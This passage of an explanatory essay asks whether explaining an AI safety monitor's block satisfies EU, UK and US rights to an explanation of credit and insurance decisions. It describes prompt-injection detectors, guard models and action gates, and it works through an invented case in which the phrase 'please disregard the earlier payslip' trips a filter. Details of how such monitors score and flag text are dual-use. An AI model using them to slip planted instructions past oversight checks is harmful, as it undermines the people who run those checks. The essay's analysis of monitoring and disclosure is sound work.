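# Does explaining an AI monitor's verdict satisfy a right to an explanation of the decision?

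## What is a monitor's verdict, and how does it differ from the decision about a person?

When a bank turns down a loan application or an insurer rejects a claim, the law in Europe and the United States often entitles the person to some account of the reasons. People usually picture a single AI model that turns the person's data into an answer, and they argue about how to explain that step. Many firms now also run a second system, a monitor, which checks what the AI reads, writes or does and can stop it. When the monitor steps in and the person doesn't get the loan, engineers can often show which words triggered it. But those words may not explain the refusal, and disclosing them may not give the person the explanation the law requires.

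Project Nemo clearly separates the two roles. The insurer Allianz has used it in Australia since July 2025 for claims over food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* lists seven AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks in several steps. One checks that the policy covers spoilage, another confirms that there was a storm, and another works out the payout. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The other two plan the work and write it up. A human claims handler then decides whether to pay.

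A *decision system* is the model, rules or AI agent that assesses a person's credit application or insurance claim on its merits. The agents for coverage, weather and payout together make up one. A *monitor* is a separate system that checks the decision system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. A safety filter is one kind of monitor. Allianz's fraud and cyber agents do similar work, but a person acts on what they find. A monitor's *verdict* is the result it returns, such as "allow" or "block". The *outcome* is what finally happens to the *affected person* (the applicant or claimant), such as a refused loan or a paid claim.

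A decision system can be much simpler than Nemo. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) includes a baseline in which a single language model reads an insurance application alongside a fixed guidebook and makes the decision from the text alone. This is fast, but anything in the text can influence the decision, which is one reason to put a monitor in front of the model.

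An *attribution* scores each part of an input by its influence on a model's output. *Occlusion* is a form of attribution that removes or masks part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Saliency* marks the parts to which the output is most sensitive, usually by using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the result to change, such as "with a larger deposit, the bank would have approved the mortgage." All of these explain the output of a particular model, and *faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced that output.

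Researchers already apply attribution to monitors. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, used LIME, a common attribution method, to find the words behind the verdicts of models that screen text for harm. In one of their examples, a cook asks how to cut the heads off some fish, and the model wrongly labels the question harmful. LIME shows that "cut off" pushed the model towards that label, while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it away.

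### Kinds of monitor and what each returns

Trained classifiers are the oldest type of safety filter still widely used for language models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish them without access to the policy itself. Anything it learns about the rules comes from what the unsafe examples have in common, so when it flags a text, it produces only a label or a score and can't cite the clause that the text violated.

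A monitor's labels can be detailed. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety models from Alibaba, returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", plus a category of harm and, for a chatbot's reply, whether the chatbot refused, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode that counts "controversial" text as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe, so one firm can block a text that another allows, even when the label is the same. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service that returns a score instead of a label. The checks described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* return a number between 0 and 1 and block nothing. One of them detects prompt attacks, which include *prompt injection*, text planted in a document or web page so that an AI will treat it as an instruction. The firm using the service sets the threshold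 and chooses what happens when a score is above it.

Other monitors are language models that read a written policy each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, applied the same approach to lending rules at the Austrian bank Erste. The prototype extracts 36 rules from the bank's corporate lending policy and checks each application against each rule. For each check, it returns one of five verdicts (compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information, manual review required) and a justification drawn from the application. In 396 checks on 11 real applications, it returned "compliant" 290 times and "manual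 review required" only twice. It caught 11 of 13 policy exceptions already known to the bank. It tends to flag too much, which Voboril prefers to flagging too little. Staff read its findings, and it cannot block anything itself.

Some of those findings concern the borrower, such as missing collateral. Others concern the bank's own paperwork, such as a blank environmental risk section in one file. Both kinds have the same format, but only the first would mean much to a company that wanted to know why it did not get its loan.

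Fraud screens are more familiar to lenders. In *What Is a Fraud Risk Score?*, written for the credit bureau Experian, Lee (2026) describes a score that estimates how likely an applicant or account is to be tied to fraud. Lee distinguishes it from a credit score because it measures intent, not ability to repay. Someone who plans never to make the first payment may still look creditworthy. In Britain, firms share fraud records through Cifas, a non-profit membership organisation. Cifas tells consumers that its information is not used to assess creditworthiness.

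Rule gates sit between an AI agent and its tools and check each action against explicit rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only one employee, John, may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The gate returns ALLOW or DENY. Cedar, the rule language, denies by default, and the sample policy contains only one permission, so the gate refuses a refund because it doesn't match that permission, not because it breaks a prohibition. The sample code also requires an amount *below* 500, so the gate would deny a refund of exactly $500, which the stated requirement permits. An accurate explanation of that verdict would have to cite the code rather than the requirement.

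The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) provides a fuller explanation. Each of its rules includes the exact sentence of written policy it enforces, and when the gate blocks an action, it returns both the rule and the sentence. For example, one rule prevents an airline's agent from changing flights on basic-economy tickets. The agent receives the explanation and can use it to plan again, but nothing in the mechanism sends it to the passenger.

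### StepSafe's ten-field verdict

Some current monitors return only a label, and others add a reason. According to the survey of guard models in *TRACE* (2026), NemotronGuard names the category of risk, and YuFeng-XGuard also generates an explanation. The guardrail in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) copies out the exact words it labelled unsafe.

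Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor, StepSafe, to check every action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The monitor receives the task, the access policy, the earlier steps and the proposed action, then writes short reasoning followed by a verdict in ten fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| act | CONTINUE, ASK (pause for clarification) or STOP |
| risk | confidence, from 0 to 100, that the agent has crossed or will cross a safety boundary |
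| obj | the data, recipient, tool or instruction at issue |
| fail | the safety requirement at stake, from 12 categories such as consent or fair treatment |
| fault | the agent's error, from 10 categories such as skipping a required check |
| harm | the consequence, from 10 categories such as loss of privacy or money |
| src | the origin of the trouble, from 8 categories such as the user's request or an outside document |
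| timing | whether the action comes before, at or after the crossing of the boundary |
| q | the clarifying question, if the verdict is ASK |
| cite | the number of the earliest record that supports the verdict |

These fields are much more useful to an auditor than "unsafe", because the auditor can check what the agent was about to do, which requirement that would have breached and where the evidence is in the record. But they only give grounds for stopping an agent. StepSafe has a category for unfair treatment of a person, but no field for whether the person qualifies for the loan, because it does not assess that.

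The main results of Gu and colleagues measure whether and when StepSafe intervenes, not whether the grounds it lists are the right ones. The smaller of two versions missed 27.6% of unsafe runs or caught them too late, and raised an alarm in a fifth of the harmless ones. The model also generates the listed grounds as text along with its verdict. Gajcin and colleagues warn that the explanations language models write for their own judgements often sound persuasive but have no causal connection to what produced the judgement.

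### From verdict to outcome

A verdict affects a person only through what the firm has set up to happen in response. AWS suggests that an application could respond to the same score above the chosen threshold by blocking the content, letting it pass, trying again or sending the case to a human. Four arrangements matter for someone waiting on a loan or a claim.

The block may become a refusal of the application. According to Cifas's notice for applicants, a lender may decide automatically that someone poses a fraud or money-laundering risk, for instance because their information does not match what they submitted before, and may then refuse the financing. A record of the risk can last up to six years and lead other firms to refuse them too.

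The monitor may also block an application that the decision system would have refused anyway. Lee recommends assessing fraud and credit risk together, and an applicant could do badly on both. If the monitor runs first and halts the application, the lender may never compute the credit score, and then it won't know whether the block changed the outcome.

A monitor's verdict may also concern only the wording of a letter and leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a decision system refuses a loan and drafts the letter, and the monitor finds another customer's account number in the draft. The monitor blocks the draft, the system writes a new one, and the applicant receives the same refusal in different words, probably without learning that a monitor was involved.

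Finally, the monitor may send the case to a human. The gate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) can let an action through, stop it, or mark it for "review" if it is lawful but consequential. A person then decides, and the system records that decision next to the agent's proposal. Some insurers already work this way. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, but cases on which the system is uncertain go to human experts. In the Australian food claims, every potential rejection goes to an experienced handler. Cifas has a similar rule, at least on paper, for its confidential intelligence reports. Member firms may treat a report as grounds to investigate someone but must not use it as the reason to reject them, whereas Cifas's fraud database can lead straight to a refusal.

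### An invented example: Ana and Ben

The following case is invented, and the formula belongs to no real lender. A lender's AI reads the documents in each applicant's file, takes three figures from them and computes a score:

Score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 2 × debt ratio in percent − 30 × missed payments

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to paying debts. The lender approves applicants who score 560 or above. Ana and Ben have the same income and debt ratio, so each has 600 + 80 − 90 = 590 points before missed payments are counted.

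| | Income (thousands) | Debt ratio (%) | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 45 | 1 | 560 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 2 | 530 |

Each file also holds a letter from the applicant's employer containing the words "please disregard the earlier payslip", as an employer might write after issuing a payslip with a mistake in it. A monitor checks the documents before the decision system reads them. It scores text from 0 to 1 for prompt injection and blocks at 0.50. Both letters score 0.91, as if somebody had planted the sentence to steer the AI, and the monitor blocks both files. (StepSafe's labels for a real attack of this kind, if the agent acted on it, would be "instruction_trust" for the failure and "external_content" for the source.)

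False alarms like this happen. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), "disregard" is one of the words that make a simple word-counting detector more likely to report an injection. A harmless question about why a phrase containing that word is risky scored 0.717, and a harmless request for help making a legal research tool harder to hijack scored 0.850.

The rate of false alarms varies widely between products. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless material that agents receive from their tools, in two standard test environments. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of it in the first and 66.9% in the second, though it had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. In the first environment, its alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agents' tasks. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged 0.0% in the first environment and 0.7% in the second. None of this material was employers' letters, but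 these figures suggest that whether a harmless sentence gets flagged depends heavily on which detector the lender bought.

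## What does European law say must be explained?

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the EU, and each writes to the lender to ask why they didn't get a loan. Three EU laws might oblige the lender to answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects anyone whose personal data a firm processes. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 protects borrowers, and the AI Act of 2024 protects people affected by firms' use of certain risky kinds of AI. Lawyers speak of a "right to explanation" under all three, but depending on the law, the lender may have to explain how it processed the data, what part an AI system played, or the decision itself. These are mostly the same when the lender uses a single model, but they can differ when a monitor is also involved.

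### The GDPR's four provisions

| Provision | When it applies | What the firm owes the person | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | When the firm collects data from the person (13) or obtains it elsewhere (14) | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences | The processing, usually before any decision |
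| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | The same information, in the same words | The processing, before or after a decision |
| Article 22 | When a decision with legal or similarly serious effects rests solely on automated processing | No such decision, with exceptions; if a contract or consent permits one, human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | The decision |
| Recital 71 | The same kind of decision | Among other safeguards, an explanation of the decision | The decision |

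The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but in none of the articles in the table. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and set out its purposes. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 also depend on Article 22. A firm owes the information about logic "at least" when it takes the kind of decision that Article 22 covers, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is Recital 71's example. If an employee takes the decision with a computer's help, the firm can argue that it owes nothing under these provisions. But the employee may contribute little to the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that people may follow a computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility.

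### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars began arguing about these provisions before the GDPR took effect. Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They relied on the phrase about meaningful information, and reasoned that explaining a trained model requires being able to put into words how its inputs relate to its predictions. So a firm would have to be able to tell people, at a minimum, which features count most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

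In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished an account of how a system works in general, such as its criteria and categories, from an account of why it reached a particular decision, such as the weight it gave to an applicant's debts. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. Before a decision, a firm can give only the general account, because there is no decision to explain yet.

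Wachter and colleagues also argued from the GDPR's wording. In their reading, Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a firm gets the data, so they can only require a general account of the system. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and should therefore mean the same thing even when the person asks after the decision. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards for automated decisions but doesn't include explanation. The European Parliament had proposed including it, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues took the omission to be deliberate and concluded that the GDPR gives people a limited "right to be informed".

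In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision is mostly illusory. A typical machine-learning model always returns the same output for the same input, so anyone who knows how the model works and what data went in can work out the decision. They also argued that the information must be meaningful to the person asking, who needs it to use the rights in Article 22.

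Their point about determinism is a good one for a single model, but it depends on having a complete account of the system, and a monitor makes that harder. Someone who had the invented lender's formula and Ana's three figures would calculate 560 points and wrongly conclude that the lender had approved her, because the formula leaves out the monitor.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court that required firms to disclose only the weights a system uses across all cases. But an Advocate General (an adviser to the EU's highest court) had meanwhile proposed that firms also give the reasons for the individual result.

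### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

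D&B had provided CK with a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was evidently based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B supplied nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

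CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B would have to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

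The CJEU interpreted Article 15(1)(h) by considering its wording, context and purpose. A person has a right to contest an automated decision, but can't exercise it properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced. The firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that the person must also be able to understand *how* the firm used them.

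The CJEU's reading is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles than to that of Wachter and colleagues. The court found the right in Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues had read as requiring only a general notice, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. It did not need to add a safeguard to the list in Article 22(3).

But the right is still mainly about processing. D&B had to explain CK's credit profile, but the judgment did not require the phone company to justify its refusal. The gap between profile and refusal was small in CK's case because the refusal followed from the profile, and under the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling a score can itself count as the decision when another firm draws strongly on it. The gap would have been larger if the phone company had run its own checks and refused her because of one of them.

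#### Why the algorithm is not enough

The expert had wanted CK to have the formula. The CJEU held that a complex formula by itself, or a detailed description of every step, would not meet the duty because the explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and these are not concise or intelligible. A firm has to find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria it relied on, even if its system is complicated.

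By the same reasoning, a printout of influence scores for every word in Ana's letter would probably fail. Even if the scores were correct, she would still have to work out how they related to her loan.

#### What a change in the data would have done

The judgment suggests that, for profiling like D&B's, a court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the monitor had let Ben's file through, for instance, the lender could have told him that his income, debts and two missed payments gave him 530 points, and that one fewer missed payment would have raised his score to the required 560. This explanation is short and specific to him, and it reveals rather little about the formula.

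The Court suggests information about variations as one way a firm might meet the standard. The firm may find another, as long as the person can understand which data it used and how. Some commentators have treated this suggestion as a rule. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says a firm must supply information about variations. The German blog datenschutz notizen reads the judgment as requiring information tied to the individual case, including the possible effects of such variations.

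#### "Actually applied"

For a case with a monitor, the most important words in the judgment may be "actually applied". D&B had described a calculation with equal weights and a favourable result, but CK's application had apparently failed because of a different result. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed this mismatch, D&B would have to explain it by describing how it had reached the actual result. A lender that sent Ana its scoring formula would be in much the same position, because the formula, though genuine, would not describe the procedure that produced her refusal.

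The Court also distinguished explaining a procedure from checking the data that went into it. The opening words of Article 15 give people access to their own data so they can check that it is correct. The Court treated CK's credit profile as something she could demand under that right. Ana might make the same argument about the monitor's score of 0.91, though a rating of one sentence in her employer's letter is less obviously data about her.

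#### Has the GDPR changed since?

Articles 15 and 22 have not changed since the Court ruled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would have reworded Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may take fully automated decisions, and let firms refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise among the member states that removed several of the proposals EDRi considered most dangerous.

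The member states did not agree on a negotiating position until 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. A separate AI law from the same package passed in July 2026, but it does not change the GDPR.

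### The Consumer Credit Directive

Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the rules of Directive 2023/2225 began to apply through national laws. The Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18(8), if the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. This intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance for the consumer to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

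The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and also its "significance and effects on the decision". The lender must therefore explain both the creditworthiness assessment and how it affected the outcome, so an explanation of the score alone would be incomplete. The requirement to explain the effect on the outcome goes further than the GDPR's wording.

The right is also easier to trigger. Górski points out that the assessment only has to involve automated processing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision based solely on it. So a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee sign off on the computer's recommendation.

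What counts as explaining the "logic" is less certain. Górski says it could mean anything from merely stating that the lender used AI to providing a full set of equations. Between these extremes, the lender could list the applicant's data or explain how the data affected this particular result. Górski treats interpretations of the GDPR as a guide because the Directive uses similar language. On that approach, *Dun & Bradstreet* would rule out both extremes.

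Górski would go further and require a *justification*: the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. Górski argues that a bank should not be able to say only that its scoring system made the decision, just as a judge can adopt an expert witness's opinion but can't write a judgment that says only that the expert has decided. Górski also reports that when researchers showed lawyers passages with the words that had most influenced an AI's classification marked, the lawyers found the format alien and hard to use.

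The Directive doesn't use the word "justification", so a court could well require less. But Górski's reading has some support in Article 18(3), which requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The sentence "Please disregard the earlier payslip" is not, in itself, a fact about Ana's finances. An explanation that left out the substantive reasons would make it hard to tell whether the lender had complied with Article 18(3).

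The lender may never have assessed her creditworthiness, because the monitor blocked her file before the decision system read it. If the lender treats that screening as separate from the assessment, it can truthfully say it has no assessment to explain. The Directive also requires lenders to notify rejected applicants of the rejection without delay, and of any automated data processing behind the assessment, but the notice doesn't have to include the reasons.

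### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of the whole decision. It lets an affected person obtain from the firm that uses an AI system a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must be based on the AI's output, though a human may have made the final decision. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

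The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. For insurance, the list includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not AI that assesses claims. If an insurer in the EU used a system like Allianz's Nemo to reject a claim for spoiled food or a pet insurance claim, the customer would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The customer could still use Article 15 of the GDPR if the rejection was fully automated.

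Even for credit, the wording fits a monitor badly. The lender has to explain the role of "the AI system", meaning the listed one, so it could describe its credit model thoroughly and say little about the filter in front of it. The lender also has to explain the main elements of the decision, and it would be harder to leave out a block that ended the application. But the right exists only where the lender based its decision on the listed system's output, and in Ana's case the credit model produced no output.

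#### Has the delay moved Article 86?

Article 86 keeps its starting date of 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The regulation changes neither Article 86 nor Annex III, and *Article 113*, the AI Act's amended timetable, still sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also describes the general date as unchanged.

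Article 86 formally applies already, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. Article 6, the rule that makes the systems in Annex III "high-risk", is postponed until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems of this kind for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not Article 6 applies.

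The second obstacle looks more serious. Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, exempts operators of high-risk systems, including the firms that use them, from the Act if the systems were on the market or in use before the postponed date and their design does not change significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use by a private lender, even after December 2027, until its design changes significantly. The recitals extend the exemption to further copies of the same type and model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

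#### Does it apply to credit at all?

Article 86(3) also limits the right, which applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that the right does not apply to credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation.

That seems too broad. "To the extent" suggests that Article 86 fills the gaps the other laws leave. For example, a loan officer might rely on an AI's credit assessment to refuse someone a mortgage. The Directive excludes mortgages, and the GDPR's duty to explain may not apply either, because a human made the decision. Article 86 would then be the only one of the three rights that applies, once people can use it.

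### The United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Firms now have more freedom to take significant decisions without human involvement, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires firms to give people information about such decisions taken about them, and to enable them to comment, get a human to intervene and contest the decision.

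Article 22C concerns information about the decision, whereas the right of access in Article 15, which the British version keeps, still concerns the logic of the processing. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was *meaningfully* involved in it, so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules. *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind British courts because it was decided after Brexit, but they may take it into account. Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be.

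For that, firms can turn to *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020. This guidance isn't binding and predates the new articles, but it draws a distinction that EU law lacks. Its six types of explanation include a *rationale* explanation, which gives the reasons that led to a decision in plain, non-technical language, and a *safety and performance* explanation, which describes the steps a firm took to make its AI system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.

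A monitor is one of those steps. If the lender told Ana that it screens all documents for planted instructions, and how often the screen raises a false alarm, that would be a safety and performance explanation. She could learn a lot about the lender's security without learning why she was refused a loan. The guidance also separates explanations of process, which show that a firm designed and ran its system properly, from explanations of outcome, which clarify the result in one case. Telling Ana that the words "please disregard" set off the filter would at least tell her something about her own file. To give a rationale for the refusal, the lender would also have to say that it never looked at her finances and that the block ended her application.

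## What must American lenders and insurers explain?

If Ana and Ben lived in the United States, they could rely on an older and narrower rule. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in the 1970s to stop discrimination in lending. The Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons in writing. It applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so Ana wouldn't have to show that the refusal was fully automated, though she might have to under the GDPR.

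The Act covers credit, not insurance claims. A separate federal regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, governs notices of denied claims under employer benefit plans, and state law governs much other insurance. If an American insurer rejected a claim for spoiled food, the customer couldn't use the lending rules, whatever part a monitor had played in the decision.

### The adverse action notice

The detailed requirements are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets. "Adverse actions" include refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them, so Ana may have to ask.

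The lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. Under the regulation, it is expressly insufficient to say that the refusal was based on the lender's "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If a scoring system marked the applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must name that factor, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

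The notice is a short list of factors, which is less than the account of procedure and principles that the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet*. But the factors must be the actual reasons for the refusal itself.

#### Picking the principal reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score and accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the chosen average.

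Suppose the monitor had let Ben's file through, and the lender had refused him on his score. With invented averages, the two methods would work like this:

| Factor | Ben's points | Average just above the pass mark | Ben's gap | Average of all applicants | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +80 | +94 | −14 | +130 | −50 |
| Debt ratio | −90 | −96 | +6 | −70 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −30 | −30 | −15 | −45 |

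The first method ranks missed payments as Ben's main reason, followed by income. The second ranks income first, missed payments second and debt ratio third. Both methods are simple attributions, and the ranking depends on the comparison group. Regulation B lets the lender choose that group.

### When a decision has several components

Neither method helps in this case, because the monitor blocked both files before the lender computed a score. The most relevant rule in the commentary covers lenders that combine a credit score with a "judgmental" assessment, in which a person reviews the applicant's record. Such a lender must take its reasons from the component that the applicant failed.

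The CFPB gives three examples. If the lender refuses an application because of the score, it must cite factors from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must be factors that the officer reviewed, even if some of them also went into the score. If the score falls in a gray band that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both components. The same approach applies if the officer's review comes first.

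This rule doesn't literally cover a detector of planted instructions, which is neither a credit score nor a loan officer. But the rule looks like an application of the general requirement to report the factors actually considered, which applies regardless of the kind of component. That requirement gives fairly clear answers about the ways a monitor can affect an outcome.

When the monitor's block becomes the refusal, as it did for Ana and Ben, the reason given must be whatever led the monitor to block. The lender can't tell Ben that it refused him because of his two missed payments. They would have led to a refusal, but the lender never scored them, so a notice that listed them would be inaccurate.

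A lender may instead run its fraud screen and its credit score together, as Lee recommends, and find that an applicant fails both. The three examples don't cover this. For scoring systems, the commentary says a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and the same principle would suggest listing factors from both.

If the monitor blocked only a draft of the refusal letter, the applicant didn't fail the monitor's check. The reasons given for the refusal should come from the score, and mentioning the block would only confuse the applicant.

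Referral to a human is a harder case. Suppose the reviewer decides that the monitor raised a false alarm, reads the file and refuses because of the applicant's debts. The lender should probably list only the debts. The alarm led to the review but wasn't a reason for the refusal, and the commentary also says that reasons for a judgmental refusal must relate to what the person deciding actually reviewed in the record. However, referral resembles the gray band, which would suggest giving reasons from both components.

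### Automatic denial

Some lenders automatically refuse applicants with a particular negative factor. The CFPB's examples are a bad credit history with the same lender, a declaration of bankruptcy, and being a minor. The lender must then disclose "that specific factor".

A monitor that rejects every application scoring above a threshold works in much the same way. A fraud screen is an easy case. If it automatically refuses anyone whose stated income doesn't match an earlier application, the mismatch is the factor the lender has to disclose. If the lender wrote only "fraud risk", the applicant couldn't tell whether the problem was their income, their address or someone else's use of their name.

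Ana's case fits the rule on automatic denial less well, because the sentence in her employer's letter isn't a negative fact about her the way a bankruptcy is. The lender could argue that the rule doesn't apply, but that wouldn't help it much. It would still owe her the specific principal reason under the general rule, and nothing else in her file counted against her.

### Could "blocked by our safety system" be a specific reason?

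Regulation B doesn't mention safety systems, so the answers below are inferences from its wording and from the commentary.

| What the lender might write | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| "Blocked by our safety system" | No. This identifies the lender's tool but no factor in the file |
| "Your security score was too high" | No. It has the same defect as saying that a credit score was too low |
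| "Missed payments" (to Ben) | No. The lender never considered them |
| "Unable to verify income" | No. The lender never tried to verify it |
| "Application incomplete" | Probably not, since both applicants sent everything the lender asked for |
| "Wording in your employer's letter that our software read as an instruction to our AI" | Probably yes |

The first wording, which cites "our safety system", is much closer to "internal standards or policies", which the regulation explicitly rejects. A lender could respond that the CFPB accepts labels as bare as "length of residence", but that label refers to something in the applicant's record that the applicant can check, while the safety system belongs to the lender.

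The last wording works because the regulation requires so little else. The lender doesn't have to show that the sentence has any bearing on whether Ana will repay, or explain why it triggered the monitor. An attribution of the monitor's verdict, put into plain words, could satisfy American law in a case like hers if it correctly identifies the text that caused the block, and if the block caused the refusal. If the lender had refused her because of her score, the same words would give the wrong reason.

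It is less clear how exact the lender must be. It might prefer to write "content of a submitted document", since telling people which words trigger a filter could help an attacker avoid them. The commentary on specific reasons contains no exception for security, but it lets the lender leave out how the factor worked. The lender could therefore quote the sentence without disclosing the threshold or the detector's name. The vaguer wording would also defeat one purpose of the notice, which is to let people correct a lender's mistakes. Ana could ask her employer for a new letter if she knew which sentence was the problem, but if she knew only that something in her documents was wrong, she might resend the same one.

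Even the good wording wouldn't tell Ana that she would have passed the credit assessment.

#### Calling the application incomplete

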